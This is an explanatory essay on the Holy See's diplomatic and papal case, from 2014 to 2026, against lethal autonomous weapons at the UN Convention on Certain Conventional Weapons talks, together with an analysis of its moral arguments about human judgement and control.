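# The Holy See's case against machines deciding to take human life

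## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and the Holy See's seat in them

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has argued since 2014 that no machine may decide to kill a person. Its diplomats make this argument at United Nations weapons talks in Geneva, and Popes Francis and Leo XIV have made it too. The talks concern lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without further human action. States hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapons. In more than ten years of meetings, they have produced principles and draft texts but no binding rule. Much of the dispute is about human control, meaning what a person must know and be able to do before a killing counts as that person's own decision.

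### From search to strike

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, services the Geneva meetings. Its *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) describes them only broadly, as weapons that can select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that watches over the laws of war, has a more detailed definition, which Glatz quotes in *Vatican official*, a Catholic news report on the talks. It is based on two "critical functions", selecting a target (which includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it.

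In rough outline, the weapon searches an area with its sensors, and its software identifies possible targets by matching what the sensors detect against stored descriptions, such as the outline of a tank or the signal of a radar. It selects one of the matches to attack, then engages it by firing or by flying into it. The weapon is autonomous if no person has to act between the search and the strike.

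People still design, program and switch on autonomous weapons. Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur, examines this human role in the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a volume with an editorial by two members of the Holy See's Geneva mission. Lambert starts from the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. He distinguishes direct supervision from indirect supervision, in which a person sets limits in advance. A commander might confine an underwater weapon to a stretch of sea to keep it away from places where civilians may be present, or set it to shut down under certain conditions. A programmer might fix the whole range of actions open to the machine and leave it to "choose" among them. In both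 cases humans limit what the weapon can do, but nobody selects the individual vehicle or person it hits.

By this standard, autonomous weapons are older than computers. Glatz calls the land mine the first autonomous weapon, since nobody decides, at the moment it explodes, whom it will kill. Unlike a mine, which stays where someone has put it, the newer weapons search for targets.

### In, on and out of the loop

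Soldiers and lawyers often describe the human role in an attack by its relation to the "loop", the cycle from finding a target to firing at it. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that attack. For example, software marks a vehicle on a screen, but the missile does not launch until the operator presses a button. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode because the crew may have only seconds to respond. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody approves the attack or is in a position to stop it. Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it.

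The meaning of "out of the loop" varies, which matters when reading Catholic texts. The editorial in the Caritas in Veritate volume reserves the term for machines that no human supervises in their programming, piloting or learning. A Harpy would not qualify, since people wrote its program and fixed what it may attack.

The usual definitions of autonomous weapons exclude two related technologies, remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems. A crew on the ground flies a remotely piloted drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, studies its video and fires its missiles. The crew's distance from the battlefield does not make the drone autonomous, though new software could. Decision-support software proposes targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. It might sift phone records and aerial images to produce a ranked list of suspected fighters. An analyst then checks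 a name, an officer approves it, and an ordinary piloted aircraft drops the bomb.

That last attack did not use an autonomous weapon. But if the officer has twenty seconds and only the machine's score to go on, it is questionable whether the officer or the machine chose the man on the list. A definition based on "without human intervention" does not cover this case, because a human intervened.

### Two duties of an attacker

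International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to every weapon. Two of its rules come up constantly in Geneva. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality is the duty not to attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain.

Suppose a camera shows soldiers loading shells onto a truck beside a bakery, where thirty people are queuing for bread. The principle of distinction allows an attack on the truck but not on the queue. It also forbids using a weapon too inaccurate to be aimed at one and not the other. Proportionality concerns the people whom a well-aimed strike on the truck would still kill. If the truck carries a few hours' supply for a single gun, thirty deaths are plainly too many. If the shells are about to go to a battery that is bombarding a town, the answer is harder,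 because the law has no formula for weighing shells against lives and someone has to make that judgment.

That person makes that judgment with whatever information is available. When Canada ratified the CCW in 1994, it attached an understanding that nobody may judge commanders on facts that come to light later, only on the information they had at the time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of certain conventional weapons* reproduces Canada's understanding, and Israel attached nearly the same words. When a commander relies on targeting software, much of the information comes from the machine.

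### How the talks work

The CCW consists of a framework treaty and five protocols, each covering one class of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States join the protocols separately. According to UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 126 states belonged to the convention in July 2023 but only 97 to the protocol on explosive remnants. Any party may propose a new protocol, and governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons have sought one. They have a precedent in the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon.

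The obstacle is the CCW's consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no party objects. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants, ended without adopting their agendas in the week before the 2026 review conference, after Russia made its consent depend on new limits on when observers could speak. Many other forums would have put the question to a majority vote. The review conference opened on 16 November with the same dispute, and Russia blocked the agenda there too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

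In 2013 the CCW parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists three of these exploratory meetings, in 2014 under a French chair and in 2015 and 2016 under a German one. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group includes every CCW party, and UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* explains that other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may also attend.

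The group agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, among them that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. It later had the narrower task of formulating, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*). Delegates therefore had to draft the contents of an agreement before anyone settled whether it would be binding. The chair kept the draft in an evolving document that delegates call the rolling text. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the chair's presentation.

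The GGE cannot turn its draft into law. The parties to the convention decide what to do with it, and they review the whole convention every five years. The sixth review conference met in December 2021 and the seventh in November 2026. At the seventh, the parties gave the group two more years and left the legal form open, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

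### A party with no army

The Holy See, not Vatican City, sits in the Geneva talks, although diplomats and journalists commonly call it "the Vatican". It has its own standing in international law, and it made treaties and exchanged ambassadors long before a 1929 treaty with Italy created Vatican City, a tiny state in Rome.

The Holy See's chief diplomat in Geneva has the title of Permanent Observer, which describes the Holy See's relation to the UN as an organisation. It has been a permanent observer state since 6 April 1964, and the General Assembly set out its rights in a 2004 resolution, which the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations* reproduces. In the Assembly it may speak, reply and circulate documents, but it may not vote or put forward candidates, and it may co-sponsor only drafts that mention the Holy See.

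The Holy See is a full party to the CCW. The Dutch Treaty Database records its accession on 22 July 1997, with effect from 22 January 1998. It therefore speaks alongside the other states, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it between India and Spain on the first morning of the GGE in 2017. It can also table working papers, as it did at the informal meeting of April 2016. Observers have a less secure right to speak. A Russian demand in 2026 would have confined those such as the European Union to a single slot at the end of the day, which any party could have cut short. As a party, the Holy See would have kept its right to speak whether or not the demand succeeded.

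As a party, the Holy See also takes part in consensus decisions. According to Løvold, a single state willing to block can halt proceedings. Løvold mentions no exception for small parties, so on paper the Holy See has the same power as Russia. This power is of limited use to a party that wants more law, because the Holy See could block a weak text but could not get a strong one past the objections of others.

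The Holy See's position would change again if states moved the subject out of the CCW. It would have no vote on a General Assembly resolution, but it could vote on equal terms at a UN treaty conference open to "all States", as the United Nations (2004) confirmed in a note on the 2004 resolution. The Holy See has signed a weapons treaty negotiated outside the CCW before. When it joined the CCW in 1997, it declared the changes to the protocol on mines "insufficient and inadequate" and backed a total ban on anti-personnel mines. It signed the Mine Ban Treaty on 4 December of that year.

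The Holy See had no mines to destroy when it signed the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. The Convention's *Holy See* notes that its first report, in 1999, declared no stockpile. The Holy See has no army or arms industry, and the Swiss Guard, its best-known armed body, exists to protect the pope. A ban on autonomous weapons would not reduce its military capability. Nobody can suspect it of seeking a battlefield advantage, but it has nothing to trade in the negotiations and no experience running a targeting system.

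### An encyclical, a speech and a statement in Geneva

The Holy See makes its case against these weapons in texts of very different authority. For Catholics, the most authoritative of these are encyclicals, formal teaching letters from the pope, such as Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, on artificial intelligence, which he signed on 15 May 2026. Encyclicals belong to the pope's ordinary teaching and are not automatically infallible, but according to the Second Vatican Council, Catholics owe such teaching a "religious submission of mind and will". This means more than a respectful hearing but less than the assent of faith that a defined dogma requires.

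A papal speech, such as Francis's to the G7 leaders in June 2024, normally carries less weight, though how much less varies. The council's constitution on the Church, *Lumen Gentium* (1964), gives three signs of how firmly a pope intends a teaching: the kind of document, how often he repeats the point, and his manner of speaking. A pope's claim in a single address may be little more than a remark, but it is much harder for a Catholic to set aside if he and his successor keep repeating it and one of them puts it in an encyclical.

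In each of these texts, the moral principle is also more binding on Catholics than the practical advice. A Catholic who accepts that no machine may decide to kill can still doubt that a new CCW protocol is the best way to prevent such decisions.

The archbishop who speaks in Geneva represents the Holy See as a government, under the pope's Secretariat of State. His statements are its official position towards other states, but they are not an exercise of the Church's teaching office, and Catholics owe them no religious assent as such. In the talks, however, delegates work from statements, working papers and proposed wording, and an encyclical has no procedural standing until a delegation brings its content into one of these. Lambert's study for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation is a scholar's argument with neither doctrinal nor diplomatic authority, but it is useful because it explains in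 detail ideas that the official texts often put in a sentence.

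## What the Holy See has said, from 2014 to November 2026

Six diplomats and two popes have made most of the Holy See's public case against autonomous weapons. Archbishops Silvano Tomasi, Ivan Jurkovič and Ettore Balestrero spoke in Geneva as Permanent Observers. Monsignor John Putzer spoke there in 2021 as chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs a mission when it has no head. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, and Daniel Pacho, a senior official in the Secretariat of State, raised the subject at larger UN gatherings. A separate mission in New York addresses the UN bodies there. The diplomats all answer to the same office in Rome and often reuse one another's wording, which sometimes appears in a pope's text too.

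### From ethical questions to a case for prohibition

Tomasi made the first statement on 13 May 2014, the opening day of the first informal meeting on these weapons. He told delegates that decisions over life and death need human involvement, and his successors have held that position. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation reprinted his speech with three later texts. On 16 April 2015, during the second informal meeting, the Geneva mission issued *The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems – Ethical Questions*, which is about three times as long as Tomasi's speech. On 7 April 2016 it submitted a working paper, *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Jurkovič, Tomasi's successor, spoke on 11 April as the third meeting opened.

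The titles of the mission's papers alone show its position becoming more definite. The 2015 paper raised questions, and the 2016 paper gave delegates grounds for a ban.

The foundation's volume also shows how close the mission was to the academics working on the subject. Dominique Lambert wrote its three studies. Stefano Saldi, of the Holy See's mission, edited the book with the foundation's director, Alice de La Rochefoucauld, and wrote the editorial with Father Antoine Abi Ghanem, also of the mission. The two diplomats adopted Lambert's vocabulary, in which an "innovative" machine is one that can teach itself or rewrite its own program. They asked how anyone could tolerate machines that go beyond the objectives a responsible person has set. They wanted states to consider prohibiting research on innovative armed robots that no human supervises, but they did not object to armed robots that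 a person still supervises.

The editorial shows that members of the mission had absorbed Lambert's analysis, and several of its points reappear in later official texts. But the editorial was not an official position of the Holy See, and it does not prove that Lambert shaped the statements of 2014 to 2016.

Jurkovič spoke again in November 2017, at the first session of the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2018 he said that states had a duty to act promptly to prevent an arms race and a rise in inequality and instability. Glatz quotes him as calling precaution and prevention "the only options that will ensure a sound and lasting outcome". Saldi and Abi Ghanem had made the same argument at more length, saying that a race in military robotics would favour the most advanced countries, widen the gap between rich and poor, and draw money away from health and education. Jurkovič also found common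 ground among the rival proposals in Geneva in the need for a multilateral approach and the need to keep the human person at the heart of decisions to use force.

Jurkovič was still speaking about the future. He wanted states to stop these weapons from becoming "the reality of tomorrow".

### A formula that passed from diplomats to a pope

Francis mentioned autonomous weapons in a video address to the UN General Assembly in September 2020, describing them as a technology that irreversibly alters the nature of war and detaches it further from human agency. The next full diplomatic text was a working paper that the Holy See's mission in Geneva submitted to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3). By then the mission had moved on from arguing for a ban to setting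 out what an agreement should contain.

Putzer spoke at the conference on 15 December. Zengarini's Vatican News report, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, says he was disappointed with how little the expert group had achieved. He asked for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision" of weapons and explained each adjective. Only adequate supervision, he said, can preserve ethical principles and keep the use of weapons within humanitarian law. Meaningful supervision implies that concern for the human person guides research and use even where no specific rule applies. Putzer tied this to the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law written for such gaps. Consistent supervision requires that a weapon never be able to contradict the main purpose a human authority has set for it.

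That third requirement closely resembles the editorial's complaint that innovative machines might depart from the objectives of the responsible political or military authority. It is the clearest case of an idea from the foundation's book appearing in a diplomat's speech, though Putzer did not use Lambert's term. The other new element in 2021 was a proposal for an international organisation for artificial intelligence. Putzer also repeated earlier calls for negotiations and a moratorium.

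Gallagher repeated the formula to a bigger audience on 26 September 2023, when he addressed the General Assembly during its annual gathering of world leaders. The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*, an Associated Press report, quotes him on the need for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems". Putzer had used the same words, except with "supervision" instead of "oversight". Gallagher also repeated the requests for a moratorium, a binding agreement and an AI organisation. The setting and the speaker's rank were new. The Associated Press counted his remarks among the most extensive on AI from the Assembly's rostrum that year.

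Less than three months later, Francis used the same three adjectives, which a chargé d'affaires had also used in Geneva, in his message for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024. He may not have taken the phrase from Gallagher's speech. The Secretariat of State helps to prepare papal messages, so the same officials could have supplied the wording each time.

Diplomats also borrowed language from popes. On 3 April 2024 the Holy See's New York mission addressed the UN Disarmament Commission, which discusses disarmament but does not negotiate treaties. In the *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024), the delegate quoted *Laudato Si'*, Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, on how technology has grown without a matching growth in "human responsibility, values and conscience". Saldi and Abi Ghanem had opened their editorial with nearly the same words.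 The delegate concluded that states should regulate emerging technologies in advance, to prevent harm.

### "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being"

In 2023 Francis said, without mentioning weapons, that it was "not acceptable" to entrust the decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm, and Gallagher quoted him at the General Assembly. Nine months after Gallagher's speech, on 14 June 2024, Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit, the annual meeting of leaders of seven large industrial democracies. *An exciting and fearsome tool* (2024), the text of his address, is mostly about artificial intelligence in general, with examples from courts and schools. In three sentences on weapons, Francis called it urgent to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", asked for a commitment to greater human control as a start, and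 concluded with the best-known sentence in the Holy See's case: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

Francis used the verb "choose" carefully. Just before this passage, he had distinguished a choice from a decision. He said that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistics, while a human being can also decide, which takes practical wisdom. Francis said that no machine should ever choose whom to kill, which in these terms is something a machine can do, because choosing is only selecting among options.

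On 9 and 10 July 2024, leaders of several world religions met in Hiroshima, a city that an atomic bomb had destroyed, to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles first signed in Rome in 2020. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies threats to human life and dignity, was among the organisers. Francis sent a message that repeated the sentence and the call for a ban from his G7 speech the month before. He had given that speech to governments, several of which were investing in military AI.

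At the weapons talks on 26 August 2024, Balestrero used the pope's words from the G7 address to tell the Group of Governmental Experts that states must safeguard "a space for proper human control" over the choices of AI programs. In his text he also referred delegates to the Holy See's 2021 working paper. He welcomed a conference on autonomous weapons that Austria had hosted in Vienna that April, and took it as evidence of a growing *conscience publique*, or public conscience. Saldi and Abi Ghanem had also used that French phrase in their editorial. The phrase has legal weight in this setting because the Martens Clause appeals to the dictates of public conscience.

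The Catholic Herald (2025) reports that Balestrero also distinguished between a choice and a decision. It quotes his version of the papal sentence as "No machine should ever make the decision to take a human life." The change, which may be the newspaper's, hardly matters in ordinary English, but it matters in Francis's terms because he held that only humans decide. The new wording would therefore replace a ban on something machines already do with a ban on something no machine can do.

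In January 2025 the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education quoted the sentence in *Antiqua et nova*, a long doctrinal note on artificial intelligence that Francis approved. By the end of his pontificate, the sentence had also appeared in a message to religious leaders, and in Geneva the Holy See's diplomats were quoting the speech it came from. For Catholics, this repetition gives the sentence more authority.

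### Leo XIV takes up the theme

Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. Two weeks later, the Holy See's New York mission kept to its earlier position in a debate on civilians in armed conflict. It said that the changing nature of warfare increasingly endangered the principle that human dignity stays at the centre even in war, and that nobody may treat a person as expendable (Holy See, 2025).

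Leo's own contribution began in December 2025. According to Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, a Catholic News Agency report, he warned that political and military leaders were increasingly shirking responsibility as they delegated life-and-death decisions to machines. He added that AI had worsened the tragedy of armed conflict.

In February 2026 Pacho raised the subject at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that is separate from the CCW. He spoke in its high-level segment, which ministers and other senior figures attend. According to Crux, a Catholic news site, the Holy See described the use of AI in weapons as a main cause of a moral crisis that had brought humanity to "a critical juncture". Crux discussed the statement alongside a memo that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had circulated the month before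 on speeding up the US military's use of AI. The setting was unusual because the Conference covers nuclear arms and other weapons of mass destruction. By raising AI there, the Holy See treated it as one of the gravest disarmament issues rather than only a subject for a treaty on particular conventional weapons.

*Magnifica Humanitas* followed in May. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers and industry, and spoke in person at its launch. The Vatican press office recorded the launch in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The central passage on weapons appears in a Polish report, PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026). Leo writes that moral judgement is more than calculation, because it requires conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. He concludes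 that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems.

The encyclical therefore goes further than Francis's sentence. It gives the prohibition more authority than a speech could, and it extends the rule from killing to any irreversible decision. On 28 August Leo told the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, which studies public administration and has no obvious connection to weapons, that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines" (quoted in Hale 2026, *Pope Leo XIV to the World’s Governments*).

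In 2018 Jurkovič wanted to prevent a future danger. In July 2026, *Inteligência artificial está sendo usada em armas autônomas letais, alerta Vaticano* (Arnold, 2026) reported a Vatican warning that lethal autonomous weapons were already using AI. The Holy See could no longer make the simpler argument that states should ban these weapons before anyone had them.

### The address of 30 October 2026

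Seventeen days before the Seventh Review Conference, Leo XIV addressed participants in a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* describes them as scientists in the field of AI. In his address, which the Vatican published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he told them that they probably shared a certain unease that, although people could see which direction AI should take, nobody was doing enough to move it that way.

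Leo began from Francis's G7 address and said that its words were more relevant than ever, but he paraphrased its famous sentence and changed the subject from machines to people. In his Italian, people should never entrust to a machine the choice to take a human life. This places the duty plainly on whoever would hand the choice over, which fits his complaint the previous December about leaders who avoid responsibility. Leo also kept the word *scelta* ("choice"). *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), an English account, uses "decision" instead, as does the Catholic Herald's quotation of Balestrero.

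Leo then offered five considerations. He said that the future of AI depends on human choices, that machines are tools and not persons, that there are some decisions nobody may delegate, and that technology should serve the common good and not a privileged few. His fifth was that the world already knows many of the right ethical principles but lacks institutions that can put them into practice, which he thought was perhaps the most urgent challenge.

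Leo discussed weapons under the third consideration, starting from police work and border control. He said that when an official puts someone on a list of suspects or into a border database, that person risks becoming a mere piece of data. He concluded that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". He cited three paragraphs of the encyclical for this, repeated its call to "disarm" artificial intelligence, and encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

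The second consideration has a longer history in the Geneva texts. Leo objected to giving AI systems rights or legal personhood because doing so could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". Saldi and Abi Ghanem had warned years earlier against an "electronic personality" for robots, civilian or military. They had also written that a machine treats a person as only a set of numbers, which is close to Leo's point about lists and databases. Many critics of AI make both arguments, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Leo drew on the foundation's book. It does show that little of the moral case had changed since the mission's early years in the talks.

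### The paper for the Seventh Review Conference

The Holy See's fullest recent statement on these weapons is CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, its working paper for the review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the paper's four parts: an introduction, a section on human dignity, a section headed "The imperative of effective and self-aware human agency", and a closing section on what should happen next. According to Payne, the paper is dated 19 November, a day before the conference closed. Unless delegations had seen a draft, it came too late to affect most of the negotiations.

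Much of the paper applies the encyclical to the work of the conference. Payne reports an argument that machines can only calculate, while moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of others as persons. This repeats the passage from *Magnifica Humanitas* almost word for word. The paper's demand for effective, conscious and responsible human control closely follows the October address. The diplomats were now using Leo's wording, whereas in 2023 and 2024 Francis had used a formula that diplomats had used first.

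InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) notes that the Holy See revived its 2021 proposal for an international AI organisation and again asked for a moratorium and a binding treaty. The paper also argues that peacekeeping and reconstruction after a war depend partly on how the two sides fought it, and that fighting must leave room for awareness of human frailty and misery. Saldi and Abi Ghanem had likewise wanted to preserve room in war for people to notice the misery of others and risk gestures of forgiveness.

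The proposed ban, by contrast, has a different scope from the one in their editorial. They had wanted states to consider prohibiting machines that learn or reprogram themselves without supervision. In 2026, Catholic Culture reports, the Holy See wanted a specific prohibition on weapons that target people and on those likely to cause casualties by accident. The ban would now depend on who may be hit rather than on what the machine can do, so a simple weapon that cannot learn could be prohibited if its program directed it at people.

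The paper also now describes the danger as present. Weapons with AI have "profoundly altered the nature of warfare", in the words of Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). The paper warns that the algorithms of opposing forces could interact in unforeseen ways and set off a rapid escalation. InfoVaticana attributes the paper's novelty to its circumstances: drones and AI systems are now in general use in Ukraine and the Middle East, and the diplomats can cite an encyclical on technology.

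The diplomats did not take up the current Catholic dispute over just war theory, the long tradition of reasoning about when a war is morally permissible. In the same week, Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia, said that Leo regards the theory as superseded. As InfoVaticana observes, the diplomats' paper does not question the lawfulness of armed defence and stays within humanitarian law. A government can therefore accept the paper's demand that a person answer for each killing without agreeing that just war theory is superseded.

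The paper also includes a warning about weapons that have a human supervisor. According to PCh24.pl, the Holy See told the conference that speed and efficiency must not be the overriding criteria for irreversible decisions, and that relying too much on automated assessments can weaken a person's independent judgement even under formal oversight.

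## Why the Holy See says a machine may not decide to kill

In a May 2014 speech, which the Caritas in Veritate Foundation reprinted, Archbishop Tomasi said that well-programmed machines could not truly replace humans in decisions over life and death. He also considered an "ethical governor", software that checks planned attacks against the law of war and blocks those that break it. He said such a program would not be enough "even if possible", because people would still have no meaningful part in the decision. He therefore argued both that machines lack abilities that a lawful killing requires and that even a machine that had them should not decide to kill.

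Better technology could prove the first claim wrong but not the second, so it matters which claim each of the Holy See's arguments supports. Four of the arguments are moral and concern prudence, conscience, the dignity of the victim and the ease of going to war. A fifth, that nobody could answer for a machine's mistakes, is as much legal as moral.

### Judgement beyond the rules

Prudence, as Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas used the word, has little to do with caution. It is the virtue of applying general principles rightly to a particular case, and people acquire it through experience. The Holy See's Geneva mission built an argument on this idea in its papers of 2015 and 2016:

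1. An attack is lawful only if it respects distinction and proportionality.
2. Applying these principles takes prudence, because someone has to interpret both the rule and the scene, and sometimes has to break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit.
3. A program can only follow rules, so it cannot have prudence.
4. Therefore nobody should leave the decision to attack to a program.

To support the second premise, the mission compared an officer to a judge. A judge has to decide which legal category a fact belongs to, fill gaps in the law and choose between conflicting norms, and the mission held in the 2015 paper that no formal logic can reproduce this work. A year later it allowed, for the sake of argument, that a machine might tell combatants from civilians, but it argued that the machine still could not judge proportionality, which involves things nobody can quantify. In the case of the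 ammunition truck beside the bakery, a program would need one number for the shells and another for the people queuing for bread. Designers of "moral machines" often supply such numbers by adopting a utilitarian ethics, which adds up gains and losses in wellbeing. The mission objected that suiting computers does not make such an ethics correct.

The third premise is the weakest. When the mission asked in 2015, "How could we programme systems that should transgress their own rules?", it conflated a program's code with the law of war. A program always executes its code, but it can break other rules in doing so. A self-driving car that crosses a solid white line to avoid a child breaks a traffic rule while executing its program exactly. The mission anticipated part of this reply in 2016, when it wrote that even a machine able to reprogram itself would still be following rules. That is true of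 the code, but it does not follow that the machine would apply the law rigidly.

The premise is also dated, because in 2015 the mission was thinking of explicit rules and genetic algorithms, which improve a program through random variation and selection. Today's language models learn from enormous numbers of examples, and they can explain why a rule's purpose calls for an exception in a case no programmer foresaw. Both language models and officers sometimes judge badly. Experiments can now partly test whether a machine weighs civilian harm as well as a trained commander does, though experts would disagree about many of the right answers.

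The Holy See's later wording rules out such an experiment. In 2021 its envoy in Geneva said that the human capacity for moral judgement "cannot be replaced by, or programmed into, a machine", according to Catholic News Agency. Archbishop Balestrero told the expert group in 2024 that no set of algorithms could replicate it, "no matter how complex", as WFIN's *Holy See urges ‘moratorium’ on development of autonomous killing weapons* reports. These statements are plausible if moral judgement means an act for which a person takes responsibility, but much less so if it means reaching the verdict a good judge would reach.

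Fourteen American scholars made human judgement part of the premise. In a court brief, the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), who do not speak for the Church, wrote that before any violent act in a just war "a particular judgment by a human must be made" about proportionality, and another about sparing non-combatants. On this view, no machine could meet the conditions, however well it performed. But the premise now contains the conclusion, and a critic will ask why the judgement has to be human. The scholars answer that such judgements are prudential and "not mere pattern matching", which is again a claim about what machines can do.

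The argument from prudence is stronger when combined with another point from the 2015 paper, that it is immoral to use a weapon whose behaviour nobody can completely control. A machine that strictly follows its instructions cannot make the exceptions that prudence requires. If its designers let it make exceptions, it may make some that its commander would have forbidden, and the commander knows less about what he is ordering. A more skilful machine would make fewer bad exceptions, but the problem would remain. Human subordinates pose the same problem, but armies accept it because a subordinate has a conscience and a court can punish him.

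### Mercy and the enemy's face

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He did not fire, partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature rather than a Fascist. The law of war would have allowed the shot, so even perfect obedience to that law would not have stopped a machine from firing.

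The mission's argument from conscience, which concerns moments like this one, drew on Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that meeting another person face to face awakens our sense of responsibility. The mission argued that war keeps some humanity only if the people who kill can also be moved to stop. That requires sharing another's suffering, which machines cannot do. When machines fight, war therefore loses its opportunities for mercy and some of the chances for talks and a lasting peace. The mission compared armed machines to psychopaths, who are insensitive to signs of distress. It also rejected simulated empathy, since detecting pain in a face is different from being moved by it, and added in 2016 that real empathy needs a body.

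In 2014, Tomasi claimed that people are innately averse to killing and that studies of soldiers confirm this, but he did not name the studies. The most famous evidence is weak. The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in battle, but later historians found no sign that he had gathered the figures. It is enough for the argument that some soldiers sometimes hold their fire out of pity, even if the aversion is not universal.

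Distance is a more serious problem, because gunners and bomber crews rarely see the people they kill. If killing were acceptable only face to face, most killing in modern war would be wrong whether or not a machine chose the target. Tomasi accepted part of this consequence. He recalled the Holy See's concern about drones in 2013 and said that autonomous weapons shared a "huge deficit" with them. Yet a drone crew may watch a man for hours before firing, and so may see more of him than an infantryman would.

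A more defensible version requires only that someone be able to stop the attack for a reason that was not in the plan. An artillery officer who learns of a wedding in the target area can refuse to fire without seeing any of the guests. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, defends a similar view on the Red Cross's law and policy blog. He sets aside the question of accuracy and objects that, when an autonomous weapon kills, nobody "holds that death in conscience and chooses it".

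Human emotion can also make soldiers behave worse. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the "ethical governor" that Tomasi rejected. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he argued that robots, though imperfect, could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. It does not act out of panic or revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

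The mission raised this objection itself in 2015 and admitted that soldiers driven by emotion or revenge commit "terrible abuses". It replied that an officer with serious training in the law and human values can do much to reduce the barbarity of war. It said this could be demonstrated but did not do so. It also compared machines with well-trained officers, while Arkin compared them with ordinary soldiers.

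A stronger reply is that a machine can restrain soldiers without killing anyone. Software that never panics could check a soldier's aim and block an unlawful shot without selecting a target. Arkin himself suggested that robots might monitor the troops beside them and report abuses. Francis's sentence does not forbid a machine to spare someone. An armed robot also does not need autonomy to hold its fire, because a person controlling it from a safe distance can wait too. Arkin's case remains strong where no operator can stay in contact with the weapon, or where events move too fast for an operator to respond.

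### The victim as data

In paragraph 198 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes, "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable." The US bishops' conference placed this passage at the head of its guide to the encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). Leo also says that nobody may delegate lethal decisions to "opaque or automated processes", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

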